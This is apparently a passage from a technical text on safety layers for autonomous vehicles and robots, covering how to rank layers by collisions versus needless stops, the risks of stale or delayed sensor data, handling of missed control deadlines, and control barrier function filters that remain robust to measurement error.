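A layer that never lets the car move has no collisions, so a rule that counts only collisions would rank it first. Ranking by expected cost can also favor this layer. In the example, its cost is 100,000 because every run counts as a stop, and this is lower than layer B's cost once C exceeds about 47,500. Setting C very high as a precaution therefore favors the layer that never lets the car move.

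The usual answer is to add a second requirement. The company could demand that the car complete at least 90 per cent of its runs, or limit how often the layer may intervene needlessly, and then choose the layer with the fewest collisions among those that qualify. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that is not agency policy, proposes limits on unnecessary activations for small aircraft. It aims for no more than one in 1,000 flight hours in cruise flight at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain. For flights that stay at the minimum clearance above mountains, it would allow up to one in ten hours.

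Needless interventions can also cause collisions indirectly. In Auto GCAS, "do not interfere" ranks above preventing collisions, partly because pilots might turn off a system that interrupts them. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* adds that repeated unnecessary pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot. In the two-layer example, suppose the car would have 200 collisions in 100,000 runs with no safety layer. If annoyed drivers switched off layer B in one run in eleven, layer B would lose its whole advantage over layer A.

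This ranking looks like a counterexample to putting critical failures first, but it still serves to reduce the total number of crashes. It also reflects a distinction between collisions that the layer fails to prevent and collisions that it causes. LeClair and colleagues include both in a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{unpreventable} + \text{unresolved} + \text{induced collisions}}{\text{collisions without the system}}.$$

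An unresolved collision is one that the system tries and fails to avoid, and an induced collision is one that it creates where there was no danger. A ratio below 1 means the system improves safety overall, but LeClair and colleagues would not treat the two kinds of collision alike. They would accept a failure to clear the terrain once in 1,000 flight hours, but an activation that creates a collision risk only once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 en route. Using a single value of C for all collisions ignores this difference.

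### Four formal objectives

Engineers can write the choice between layers as an optimisation problem in at least four ways. Let J be the ordinary loss for a run, here 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. Let g be the margin from the previous section, which is negative after a critical failure.

A hard constraint permits no critical failure under any condition x in a stated set X:

$$\min \mathbb{E}[J] \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } x \in X.$$

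A chance constraint permits critical failures up to a stated probability:

$$\min \mathbb{E}[J] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(g < 0) \le p_{\max}.$$

Expected cost sets no limit and puts a price on each failure:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}[J] + C \cdot P(g < 0).$$

Tail-risk measures look only at the worst outcomes. The most common is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction β of runs. If Z is the total cost of a run, including C for a collision, the objective is

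$$\min \; \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \inf_z \left\{ z + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, Z - z)]}{\beta} \right\}.$$

The objectives can disagree about the same test results.

| Objective | Setting | Better layer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | No collisions in any tested condition | Neither qualifies |
| Chance constraint | At most 1 collision in 1,000 runs | A |
| Chance constraint | At most 1 collision in 10,000 runs | B |
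| Expected cost | C = 100 | A |
| Expected cost | C = 1,000 | B |
| CVaR | Worst 1 per cent of runs | B, if C is above 1 |
| CVaR | Worst 5 per cent of runs | B, if C is above about 223 |

A hard constraint gives the strongest guarantee but may leave the machine with no action it can take. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a rescue robot that has to cross rubble. It may find no acceptable path to the victims if it plans for the worst case, but planning for the average may lead it to take a route where it gets stuck.

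A chance constraint should cover the whole run, because small risks at each check add up. They can add up even within one check if the primary controller can try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues consider a layer that has a 5 per cent chance of admitting each unsafe proposal. If its errors are independent and the primary controller keeps making unsafe proposals until one passes, the chance that one passes is 40 per cent within ten attempts and 92 per cent within fifty.

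Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using constraints instead of fixed penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is accountability. Raising a permitted collision rate visibly changes the requirement, but lowering the penalty C has the same effect and can look like routine tuning. Another reason is that there may be no penalty that leads to the solution a constraint would give.

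A third layer, M, shows how that can happen. Suppose it stops 3,500 times and collides 10 times. Under a limit of 10 collisions, M is the best choice, since A breaks the limit and B stops more often. But minimising expected cost never selects M, because A has the lowest expected cost when C is below 223 and B does when C is above 223. Someone certain of C can reply that M is the wrong choice, so the example supports constraints only when the limit is better known than C. Ramirez and colleagues themselves accept penalties for soft preferences and warn that a constraint satisfied in training may not hold on new data.

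CVaR is far more sensitive to collisions than the plain average. In the example, the worst 1 per cent is 1,000 runs, made up of 20 collisions and 980 stops for layer A, and 2 collisions and 998 stops for layer B. B is therefore better as long as a collision is weighted more heavily than a stop. However, this calculation leaves out 4,000 of B's stops. With the worst 5 per cent, all the stops count again, and the break-even value of C returns to 223. Choosing β is therefore as much a value judgement as choosing C.

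A related measure, value at risk, is the cutoff that a fraction β of the runs exceeds. It does not measure how bad those runs are. At 1 per cent it is 0 for layer A and 1 for layer B, so it favours A. It is used mainly in chance constraints. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies both measures to the low end of the margin. If either is at least zero at level β, the margin is non-negative with a probability of at least 1 − β.

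CVaR also gives some protection against wrong probabilities. *RAP* (2022) explains that it equals the highest expected cost over a range of probability models near the original one. At the 1 per cent level, the range includes models that make a bad outcome up to 100 times as likely as it was in the tests. A failure that never occurred in the tests has zero probability in all of these models, so CVaR gives no protection against it.

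### Measuring conservatism

All of these objectives need a measure of how much the safety layer interferes. Interventions are easy to count, but the count includes necessary ones as well as unnecessary ones. After a real intervention, nobody can observe what the rejected action would have done, but in a simulation testers can rerun the same case without the layer. At Park and colleagues' junction, the controller alone collided in 4, 12 and 15 of 100 cases with three, four and five vehicles respectively. The layer removed all the collisions and intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases. It therefore intervened in 4, 10 and 27 per cent of the cases that would have ended without a collision.

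Another approach is to test the system in situations where it should do nothing. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), aviation engineers count the alerts in encounters where two aircraft fly level, exactly 500 feet apart vertically. On one set of encounters, ACAS X produced 9,919 of these alerts, compared with 14,912 for its predecessor, and was also safer overall. A better layer can therefore reduce both collisions and needless interventions. For layers that cause detours instead of stops, *RT-Safe* weights each success by the length of a reference route divided by the distance travelled.

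Poor sensing limits how far such improvements can go. Wan and colleagues consider two states that require different decisions, such as an empty street and a street with a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. Driving on is safe in the first and unsafe in the second. They prove that for any layer,

$$P(\text{false admission}) + P(\text{needless refusal}) + \delta \ge 1,$$

where δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The proof is short. Changing the street from one state to the other can change the probability of any decision by at most δ. A layer that rarely admits the action when the pedestrian is there can therefore admit it only slightly more often when the street is empty.

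If the sensor data look the same in both states, a layer that wrongly lets the car drive on no more than 1 per cent of the time must refuse at least 99 per cent of the time when the street is empty. If δ is 0.7, it must still refuse at least 29 per cent of the time. The theorem concerns one particular action, so the car can avoid this trade-off by choosing another that is safe in both states, such as slowing down. If a layer is designed to remain safe under poor sensing, poor sensing makes it more conservative.

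### Overlap in learned representations

Information can also be lost when the computer processes what the sensors recorded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies this in robots that plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The network compresses each observation into a list of numbers called a latent. A safety filter that reads only the latent has to treat two situations with the same latent alike, even if only one is safe.

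To measure the resulting conservatism, the researchers sorted recorded actions into cells with similar latents and similar actions. They labelled an action a hazard if it led to a contact that braking afterwards could not prevent, or caused one before the braking began. If cell j contains aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards, the overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

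To refuse every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell that contains one, including all the safe actions there. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while still refusing every recorded hazard.

The test used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. The block was visible in the camera images but did not affect the readings of the ball's position and speed. The researchers compared three designs: a filter on an unchanged world model, a filter on a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a filter with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2 per cent of hazards.

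| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% | 4% |
| Labels added to world model | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% | 7% |

The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two designs, and the ball reached as many goals with it as with no filter. It also had the most contacts of the three, mostly with walls. The second design had the fewest contacts, but the ball reached less than half as many goals with it, which is the same trade-off as between layers A and B.

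The column for block hazards supports the case against relying on averages. All three filters met the 2 per cent target for hazards as a whole, but the filter on the unchanged world model accepted 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block, because the model's latent did not retain the block's position. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, this filter never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one.

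The overlap depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many latent cells, it fell to 37 per cent for the separate encoder, so comparisons are fair only at the same resolution. Refusals also depend on how well the filter's classifier learns. The same type of classifier refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions when given the exact state, more than with the separate encoder. The study covers one maze and one world model. Its 2 per cent guarantee applies to random actions like those in the calibration data, and a planner may propose different ones.

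### A guarantee on restrictiveness

Park and colleagues instead limit conservatism through the design of the filter. For each proposed action, their filter draws N random plans for what the machine could do next. If at least one plan is safe, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it follows a stored plan, as Black-Box Simplex does.

They call a filter ε-restrictive if it intervenes only when a newly drawn plan would be safe with a probability of at most ε. This holds with a confidence of at least 1 − β (β here is the permitted chance of error) if

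$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\right).$$

For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the filter needs 757 plans. If more than a tenth of the possible draws were safe, 757 unsafe ones in a row would be almost impossible.

The guarantee depends heavily on how the filter samples its plans. Park and colleagues compared their method, which spreads plans over several routes around an obstacle, with one that concentrates them around a single route. They tested both from every free position on a fine grid, with the robot at the same speed and heading each time.

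| Plans per check | ε | Interventions, several ways | Interventions, single way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 379 | 0.2 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 0.1 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 0.01 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

Generating twenty times as many plans reduced interventions by less than 4 per cent, while drawing plans from a wider range reduced interventions by almost a fifth. In a separate run, the single-way filter left the robot stuck before it reached its goal. Both filters satisfy the same guarantee, because a filter whose plans never include passing on the left is still correct when it classifies all of those plans as unsafe. Park and colleagues therefore say that ε cannot serve as an absolute measure of restrictiveness. Like the guarantees of classic safety filters, this one also assumes that the measured state is exact.

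## Stale data and limits on its age

An accurate measurement can still cause a crash if it is too old. In the braking example, a single number t stood for how late the brakes came on. In a real machine, t is the sum of several smaller delays, most of which vary from cycle to cycle. A safety layer can reject data above a certain age, or it can calculate what has probably changed since the measurement.

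### The age of a measurement

What matters is how old a measurement is when the action based on it takes effect. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, define this age for robots as

$$s = t_{\text{execute}} - t_{\text{capture}}.$$

Suppose a car brakes in response to a camera image.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The camera collects light | 10 ms |
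| Transmission | The image travels to the computer | 15 ms |
| Queueing | The image waits for earlier work to finish | 25 ms |
| Inference | A neural network finds the obstacle, and the safety layer checks the action | 100 ms |
| Actuation | The brakes build up pressure | 50 ms |

The total is 200 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. Published delay figures often cover only some of these stages. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026), for example, counts the time from acquiring an observation to having the action ready, and leaves out observation latency for simplicity.

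The safety layer decides when the image is 150 milliseconds old, before the brakes take another 50 milliseconds to act. To enforce a 200-millisecond limit on the image's age when the brakes act, it has to include those 50 milliseconds in its calculation.

A constant delay is the easiest to handle, because a designer can measure it once and allow for it. Variation in the delay, called jitter, is harder. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that caches and other features of modern processors make computing times vary widely, with rare but very long delays. The true upper bound on computing time is therefore hard to find, and a cautious estimate is far too long for almost every cycle. Jitter can also make readings arrive out of order, so a computer that uses the latest arrival may replace a newer picture of the road with an older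 one.

When messages go missing, the newest reading gets older. At ten readings a second, three losses in a row add 0.3 seconds to its age. The worst case is an old value with a new timestamp. For example, a camera driver that has received no new frame might resend the previous one stamped with the current time, and the image would then look fresh to every later component.

### How uncertainty grows with age

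Suppose an object is moving at speed v when the sensor measures it, and it can accelerate by at most a. After a time τ its speed is at most v + aτ. Adding up the distance over an age t gives the furthest it can have moved:

$$\int_0^t (v + a\tau)\, d\tau = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2.$$

If the safety layer knows v, it can assume that the object kept a constant speed and move the old position forward by vt. The remaining error is then at most at²/2 in either direction. For a car at 20 metres per second that can speed up or brake at 6 metres per second squared, the figures are:

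| Age | Furthest the car can have moved | Error left after assuming constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.03 m | 0.03 m |
| 0.2 s | 4.12 m | 0.12 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.75 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 s | 23 m | 3 m |

Prediction removes most of the error when the data is recent, but the remaining error quadruples each time the data's age doubles. An error in the measured speed adds further error in proportion to the age. If the obstacle can also move, its possible movement adds to the total.

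An old speed reading can be as harmful as an old position. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that accelerates at 6 metres per second squared for 0.2 seconds reaches 21.2 metres per second. With the brakes from the earlier example, it then needs 37.5 metres to stop instead of 33.3, an error about as large as the one caused by the outdated position.

### Timestamps, watchdogs and age limits

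To calculate a reading's age, the safety layer needs a timestamp from the moment of capture. If the computer adds the timestamp on arrival, the calculated age leaves out exposure and transmission time. Timestamps also help explain accidents. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can miss a grasp because its position estimate was stale, the grasp was unsuitable, or it moved too late. They note that only evidence from the components involved can distinguish these causes.

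A timestamp from another device is useful only if the two clocks agree. The computer can check this by sending the sensor a message at time T₁ on its own clock. The sensor records the arrival at T₂ and its reply at T₃ on the sensor's clock, and the reply reaches the computer at T₄. If both messages take equally long, the sensor's clock is ahead by

$$\theta = \frac{(T_2 - T_1) + (T_3 - T_4)}{2}.$$

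If the messages don't take equally long in both directions, the error in the estimated clock offset is at most half the total travel time, so an exchange with 10 milliseconds of travel determines the offset to within 5 milliseconds. The computer has to repeat the exchange because clocks drift. A sensor clock that gains 50 microseconds every second is 0.18 seconds ahead after an hour, which makes its readings look 0.18 seconds younger than they are. Someone who can slow down the messages in one direction can also shift the estimate, unless the computer discards slow exchanges.

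A watchdog timer is simpler and needs no synchronised clocks. It counts down from a set value, and each new message resets it. If it reaches zero, the system halts the machine or switches to the backup controller. But the timer only measures the time between arrivals, so readings that are each a second old will keep resetting it if they arrive every tenth of a second.

An age limit blocks any action based on data older than a set value. The layer subtracts the data's timestamp from the current time, adds the time the actuators will need, and compares the result with the limit. It has to do this every cycle, because a check that runs only when a message arrives won't run if messages stop.

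| Timing fault | Watchdog timer | Age limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long constant delay | Does not react | Blocks the action |
| Jitter | Reacts only to long gaps | Blocks the action when data are too old |
| Dropped messages | Reacts | Blocks the action once the last reading is too old |
| Old value with a new timestamp | Does not react | Does not react |

The fault in the last row requires a different check, such as a counter that the sensor itself adds to each frame, so that a repeated frame has a repeated number.

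The limit can be based on control performance. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines a task's maximum admissible delay as the largest delay that can affect every run of the task while its nominal control cost stays below a threshold. A safety layer's limit should instead be based on the distance to a critical failure, because a controller with a low control cost in nominal operation can still be too slow in an emergency.

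### An age limit in the braking example

The car in the braking example has a margin of 10 metres. If its designer reserves 6 metres for range bias, 4 metres remain for delay, and the car covers that distance in 0.2 seconds. The designer therefore limits the data's age to 0.2 seconds, counted up to the moment the brakes take effect, and has the layer brake to a halt whenever the data are older.

With this limit, no delay can cause a collision as long as the bias is at most 6 metres. The car keeps driving only while its newest reading is above 43.3 metres and at most 0.2 seconds old. Even if that reading was 6 metres too high, the wall was more than 37.3 metres away when the sensor took it. The car has covered at most 4 metres since, so it still has the 33.3 metres it needs to stop. This holds whether the data are late from the start or stop arriving just before the braking point.

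| Delay | Range bias | No age limit | Limit of 0.2 s | Limit, but false timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 6 m | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 0.3 s | None | Stops in time | Halts early, needlessly | Stops in time |
| 0.3 s | 6 m | Hits the wall | Halts early | Hits the wall |
| 0.6 s | None | Hits the wall | Halts early | Hits the wall |
| 0.15 s | 8 m | Hits the wall | Hits the wall | Hits the wall |

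If a faulty component stamps every reading with the current time, the limit never takes effect and all the original failures return. A smaller clock error only weakens the limit. If the sensor's clock is 0.15 seconds ahead, the layer accepts data up to 0.35 seconds old, and the car is safe only if the bias is no more than 3 metres.

The limit also makes the layer more conservative. Without bias the car could tolerate a delay of 0.5 seconds, but now it halts for anything above 0.2, even on an empty road where a delay of several seconds would be harmless. A limit that depends on the surroundings would avoid some of these stops. For instance, with the wall 100 metres away and a bias of up to 6 metres, the car could safely drive on data 3 seconds old. Xu and colleagues describe a framework called SOTERIA that takes the surroundings into account. It feeds worst-case delays into a simulation of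 the controller, the machine and its environment, because the same delay can be safe in one place and unsafe in another.

### Predicting the present

Instead of rejecting old data, a system can use them to calculate the present state. For the machine's own motion it has the information to do this, because it knows which commands it has issued since the measurement. Engineers often model a machine near its normal operating point by x[k+1] = Φx[k] + Γu[k], where x[k] is the state in cycle k, u[k] is the command, and Φ and Γ describe the physics. If the newest measurement is d cycles old, the present state is

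$$\hat{x}[k] = \Phi^d x[k-d] + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \Phi^{i-1}\,\Gamma\, u[k-i].$$

The first term is where the machine would be without any commands, and the sum adds the effect of each command since. *VLASH* (2025) applies the same idea to robots controlled by large neural networks. Before the network computes its next actions, the method predicts the robot's own state at the time those actions will begin. It still uses the old camera image, so it cannot account for a cup that someone has moved since the image was taken.

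A safety filter for a known delay runs its usual check on the predicted state. If the model is exact and the assumed delay is correct, the filter's usual guarantee holds once its first command takes effect. The filter cannot change anything before then, so the machine has to start in a state from which the commands already under way do no harm. For the car, a delay of 0.2 seconds raises the distance it needs from 33.3 to 37.3 metres. If the filter assumes a delay of 0.1 seconds and the true delay is 0.2, the predicted position is wrong by 2 metres.

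Designers can make a variable delay constant by holding every result until a fixed time. Xu and colleagues describe a scheme called logical execution time, in which each command takes effect at the start of the next control period, even if the computer finishes it earlier. This makes prediction easier, but most cycles use older data as a result, and the scheme fails if a computation takes longer than the period.

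Sometimes a system has to choose between a rough estimate now and a better one later. Xu and colleagues compared a small neural network on the machine with a larger one on a remote server. The average deviation from the ideal path was 114 with the small network alone, 41 with the remote one alone and 27 with a controller that used both. In one setting, the remote network alone did best at delays of up to 30 milliseconds, but from 40 milliseconds upwards its estimates were old enough that adding the fresher, less accurate ones helped.

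### Missed deadlines

If a control program misses the deadline for a computation, the actuator receives no new command. The designer has to decide what happens to the late computation and what the actuator does in the meantime. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) defines two common strategies for the late computation. Kill terminates it at once, and Skip-Next lets it continue into the following period. The actuator can hold the last command, which is one way to freeze, or apply a command of zero.

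When a command is lost, an actuator can hold the previous command or apply zero. Schenato (2009), in *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?*, compared the two for commands lost at random and found that neither is always better, even for systems with a single state variable. The previous command is probably close to the right one, but in a stable system the right command also tends towards zero. The better choice depends on the loss rate and on how heavily the designer weights errors against control effort. If a single-variable system's deviation grows by a factor λ in each uncontrolled step, no linear feedback can stabilise it once the probability of a loss reaches 1/λ². For growth of 10 per cent a step, that is about 83 per cent.

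This tolerance depends on losses being independent, but real losses often come in bursts. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems*, tested bursts on a real Furuta pendulum, which a rotating arm keeps upright. The controller ran every 10 milliseconds and missed 20 deadlines in a row. The researchers repeated this 500 times for each strategy and measured performance by combining the pendulum's deviations with the control effort.

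| Late computation | Peak cost when holding | Peak cost when commanding zero |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | 34 times normal | 4.0 times normal |
| Skip-Next | 44 times normal | 3.7 times normal |

Holding did so badly because any held command other than zero keeps pushing the pendulum further from upright. The largest peak came after the burst, when the controller resumed and had to correct the accumulated error. Friction in the real pendulum helped the zero command, which did somewhat worse in simulation. The burst lasted 0.2 seconds, the same as the car's age limit. In the study's model, without control, a small tilt grows by about 70 per cent in that time if the pendulum starts at rest, and by more if it is already falling. An age limit that suits a car could therefore be too long for the pendulum.

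Xu and colleagues report nearly the opposite result for other machines. In models of an aircraft's pitch control and a small racing car, holding with Kill gave the smallest deviation from the ideal path at all 100 points compared. In a model of electric steering, commanding zero did slightly better. Skip-Next was never best. These machines don't fall over when a command persists a little too long, which probably explains much of the difference from the pendulum. Vreman and colleagues also analysed 133 models of industrial plants and concluded that the choice of command is extremely important to how much performance suffers.

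Many studies test only whether the system remains stable. *Control-System Stability* (Maggio, Hamann and colleagues, 2020) analyses stability by the number of consecutive missed deadlines, using the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth per step that any permitted sequence of hits and misses can cause. A value below 1 means that deviations eventually die out, but they may first become dangerously large. Xu and colleagues calculated that the racing car, with a command of zero after each miss, deviates by at most 0.0070 if it never misses two deadlines in a row. If it may miss two in a row, the bound rises to 0.0169, above the safety limit of 0.01. The joint spectral radius was below 1 in both cases, so the stability test could not have revealed this possible violation. The bound is conservative, and the car might stay within the limit in practice.

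Deadline misses can be deliberate. Xu and colleagues scheduled five vehicle controllers on a processor that could run only two of them in each period. They report that the schedule passed an exact safety check, but their table lists a deviation of 0.157 for a DC motor's controller, above its limit of 0.1. The other four controllers were within their limits. Another option is to make the controller adapt to misses. *Deadline-Miss-Adaptive Controller Implementation for Real-Time Control Systems* (2022) reports that this improved both performance and robustness.

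For the car approaching the wall, commanding zero acceleration is no safer than holding the last command, because the car would coast into the wall at 20 metres per second. The layer has to command full braking.

### Delay in large robot policies

Delay has become a bigger problem as robots have begun to use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Jung and colleagues timed four of them. An inference took 117 to 396 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, the RTX 4090, and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit in a robot. Contact-heavy tasks need a new command about every 33 milliseconds.

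The models make up for this by producing a chunk of 8 to 16 actions at a time. The robot can wait for each new chunk or request it while carrying out the previous one. Waiting keeps the observations fresher but interrupts the movement. Either way, if something happens just after the camera takes an image, the model can only respond in the next chunk. *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time robot policies has mostly aimed at smooth transitions between chunks and has often overlooked reaction time.

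Jung and colleagues ran 43,200 simulated episodes in which the robot requested the next chunk with 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the current one left. Requesting it at 50 per cent instead of 10 made the robot up to 3.9 times as fast but lowered its success rate by up to 56 percentage points. On the desktop card, success rates fell by 15 to 20 points for the two more robust models and by 31 to 49 points for the other two.

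They attribute the loss to staleness, but in their settings the images behind each chunk's first action got no older in seconds. For one model, GR00T N1.6, that age was about 214 milliseconds at every setting, because the researchers shortened the control period as they increased the overlap. The number of actions the robot had carried out since the image grew from two to eight. This fits the formula for position, where speed matters as much as age. A fixed limit in seconds would have treated the best and worst settings alike. The robot also had less time to complete each action, which may have caused part of the loss.

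In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) varied the delay by giving a smaller model, SmolVLA, observations from up to 20 control steps earlier (0.4 seconds at 50 commands a second). The study compared four remedies on 40 simulated tasks, with ten runs of each task per setting.

| Remedy | Success without delay | Success at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
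| None | 61% | 10–12% |
| Fit each new chunk to the actions already under way | 75% | 20% |
| Train the model with simulated delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| Move the robot's state forward | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| Correct each action with the latest observation | 70% | 58% |

The result for moving the state forward is an upper limit, because the test used the true future states from recorded demonstrations, which a working robot would not have. The last remedy did not use future states. At every step, a small second network adjusted the large model's outdated action based on the current observation, which added about 75 per cent to the computation per chunk.

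The expected delay is less certain. Agouzoul lists an estimate of 31 milliseconds for the model π0 on an RTX 4090, based on the hardware's limits. On the same card, Jung and colleagues measured average worst-case round trips of 136 milliseconds for its successor, π0.5, including data transfer and processing before and after inference. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) reports a starting delay on real robots of about six control steps, or 120 milliseconds, including 10 to 20 milliseconds from the local network. An age limit based only on the hardware estimate would stop a robot with such delays almost continuously.

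Jung and colleagues propose that a robot's software should keep a timestamp and a "staleness budget" for its latest observation, but they haven't built such a system. Both simulation studies count completed tasks, so they don't show how often delay led to collisions. A safety layer with its own fast sensors could check a slow model's actions against a recent state, but not if it relies on the large model to interpret the camera images, because its data would then be as old as the model's.

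## Checking actions against the worst state the sensors allow

Age limits do not catch a reading that is recent but wrong. A safety layer can guard against such errors by permitting an action only if it is safe in every state in the uncertainty set.

With an ordinary layer, the car from the first example hits the wall if its radar reads 30 metres when the true distance is 27. A layer that checks every distance from 27 to 33 metres rejects the proposed acceleration, because the car might have only 24.99 metres left after a tenth of a second and would need 25.5 metres to stop. The layer brakes at once instead, and if the wall is 27 metres away, the car stops 2 metres from it. If the wall is 33 metres away, the car brakes earlier than it has to.

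For a car approaching a wall, the worst state is always the one with the shortest distance and the highest speed. For a robot between two obstacles, the worst state is harder to find because it depends on which way the robot turns. The safety layer also has to find it many times a second. Researchers have adapted two kinds of safety filter to do this, based on control barrier functions and Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

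### Control barrier functions

Let h be a control barrier function, which falls to zero at the edge of the safe set and is negative outside. Suppose the machine's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The rate of change of h then has two parts. Control engineers write L_f h for the part that occurs without any action and L_g h · u for the part due to the action. The filter permits an action if

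$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, the right-hand side is zero, so h must not fall. A machine that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition stays there.

Suppose a cart obeys speed commands instantly and must not cross a line on the floor. If h is its distance d from the line, u is its speed towards the line and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5d. The cart may move at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and has to slow down as it gets closer. If its sensor overstates the distance by 1 metre, the filter permits speeds up to 0.5(d + 1), so the cart is still moving when it reaches the line and stops 1 metre past it.

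### Allowing for a known error bound

To cover every state in an uncertainty set X, the filter needs a single action u for which

$$\min_{x \in X} \big[ L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \big] \ge 0.$$

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out that this can be difficult to verify and to enforce in real time. They replace it with a stricter condition that uses only the estimate x̂ and a bound ε on its error:

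$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u - \epsilon\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 \lVert u \rVert) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat{x})).$$

The constants ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ are the maximum rates at which L_f h, α(h) and L_g h change with the state. Since the true state is at most ε away from the estimate, L_f h can differ between the two by at most εℓ₁, and the other terms are bounded in the same way. An action that meets the condition at the estimate with this margin therefore also meets the ordinary condition at the true state. The term with ‖u‖ discourages large actions when their effect on safety is uncertain.

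For the cart, only α(h) varies with distance, so the condition is simply u ≤ 0.5(d̂ − ε), where d̂ is the measured distance. In general, the filter can find a suitable action only if

$$\epsilon < \max\left\{ \frac{\lVert L_g h(\hat{x}) \rVert}{\ell_3},\; \frac{L_f h(\hat{x}) + \alpha(h(\hat{x}))}{\ell_1 + \ell_2} \right\}.$$

The first term is large where the actuators influence h strongly and steadily, and the second is large where the machine would be safe without any action. If the error bound exceeds both, no action meets the condition.

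Dean and colleagues tested the measurement-robust filter on a simulated Segway that had to stay nearly upright. With a constant 0.2 subtracted from the measured tilt, an ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The same happened when a model trained on 800 images estimated the tilt and position from a camera. The largest estimation error under the robust filter in that test was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem technically did not cover the run, although the Segway stayed safe.

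A learned estimator's error is hard to bound. As Dean and colleagues note, machine learning research usually studies average error, but the filter needs a limit that holds at every state. They suggest collecting more training data around the states where the filter can tolerate the least error.

### Robustness without a known bound

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a filter that a designer can build without knowing the error bound. A common version of their condition is

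$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u + \alpha(h(\hat{x})) \ge \gamma_1 \lVert L_g h(\hat{x}) \rVert + \gamma_2 \lVert L_g h(\hat{x}) \rVert^2,$$

where the designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂.

The method treats an estimation error as an error in the action. A controller that receives the wrong state issues a somewhat different command from the one it would have issued for the true state. If the command changes by at most L_k for each unit of error in the state, an error of size δ changes it by at most L_kδ. The term with γ₁ fully compensates for this as long as

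$$\delta \le \frac{\gamma_1}{L_k}.$$

Up to that size of error, the machine stays in the original safe set. With larger errors, the theorem guarantees only that it stays in a larger set,

$$h(x) \ge \alpha^{-1}\!\left( -\frac{(L_k \delta - \gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2} \right),$$

and γ₂ determines how quickly this set grows. If L_k has no finite value for the whole state space, there is also an upper limit on the error, beyond which even this guarantee ends.

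The table compares the filters on the cart. The measurement-robust filter assumes an error of at most 1 metre. The robust filter uses γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.25, which also guarantees that the cart stays in the original set for errors up to 1 metre.

| Filter | Top speed at a measured 10 m | Stops with an exact sensor | Stops if the sensor reads 1 m too long | Stops if the sensor reads 2 m too long |
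|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 m/s | At the line | 1 m past it | 2 m past it |
| Measurement-robust | 4.5 m/s | 1 m before it | At the line | 1 m past it |
| Robust | 4.25 m/s | 1.5 m before it | 0.5 m before it | 0.5 m past it |

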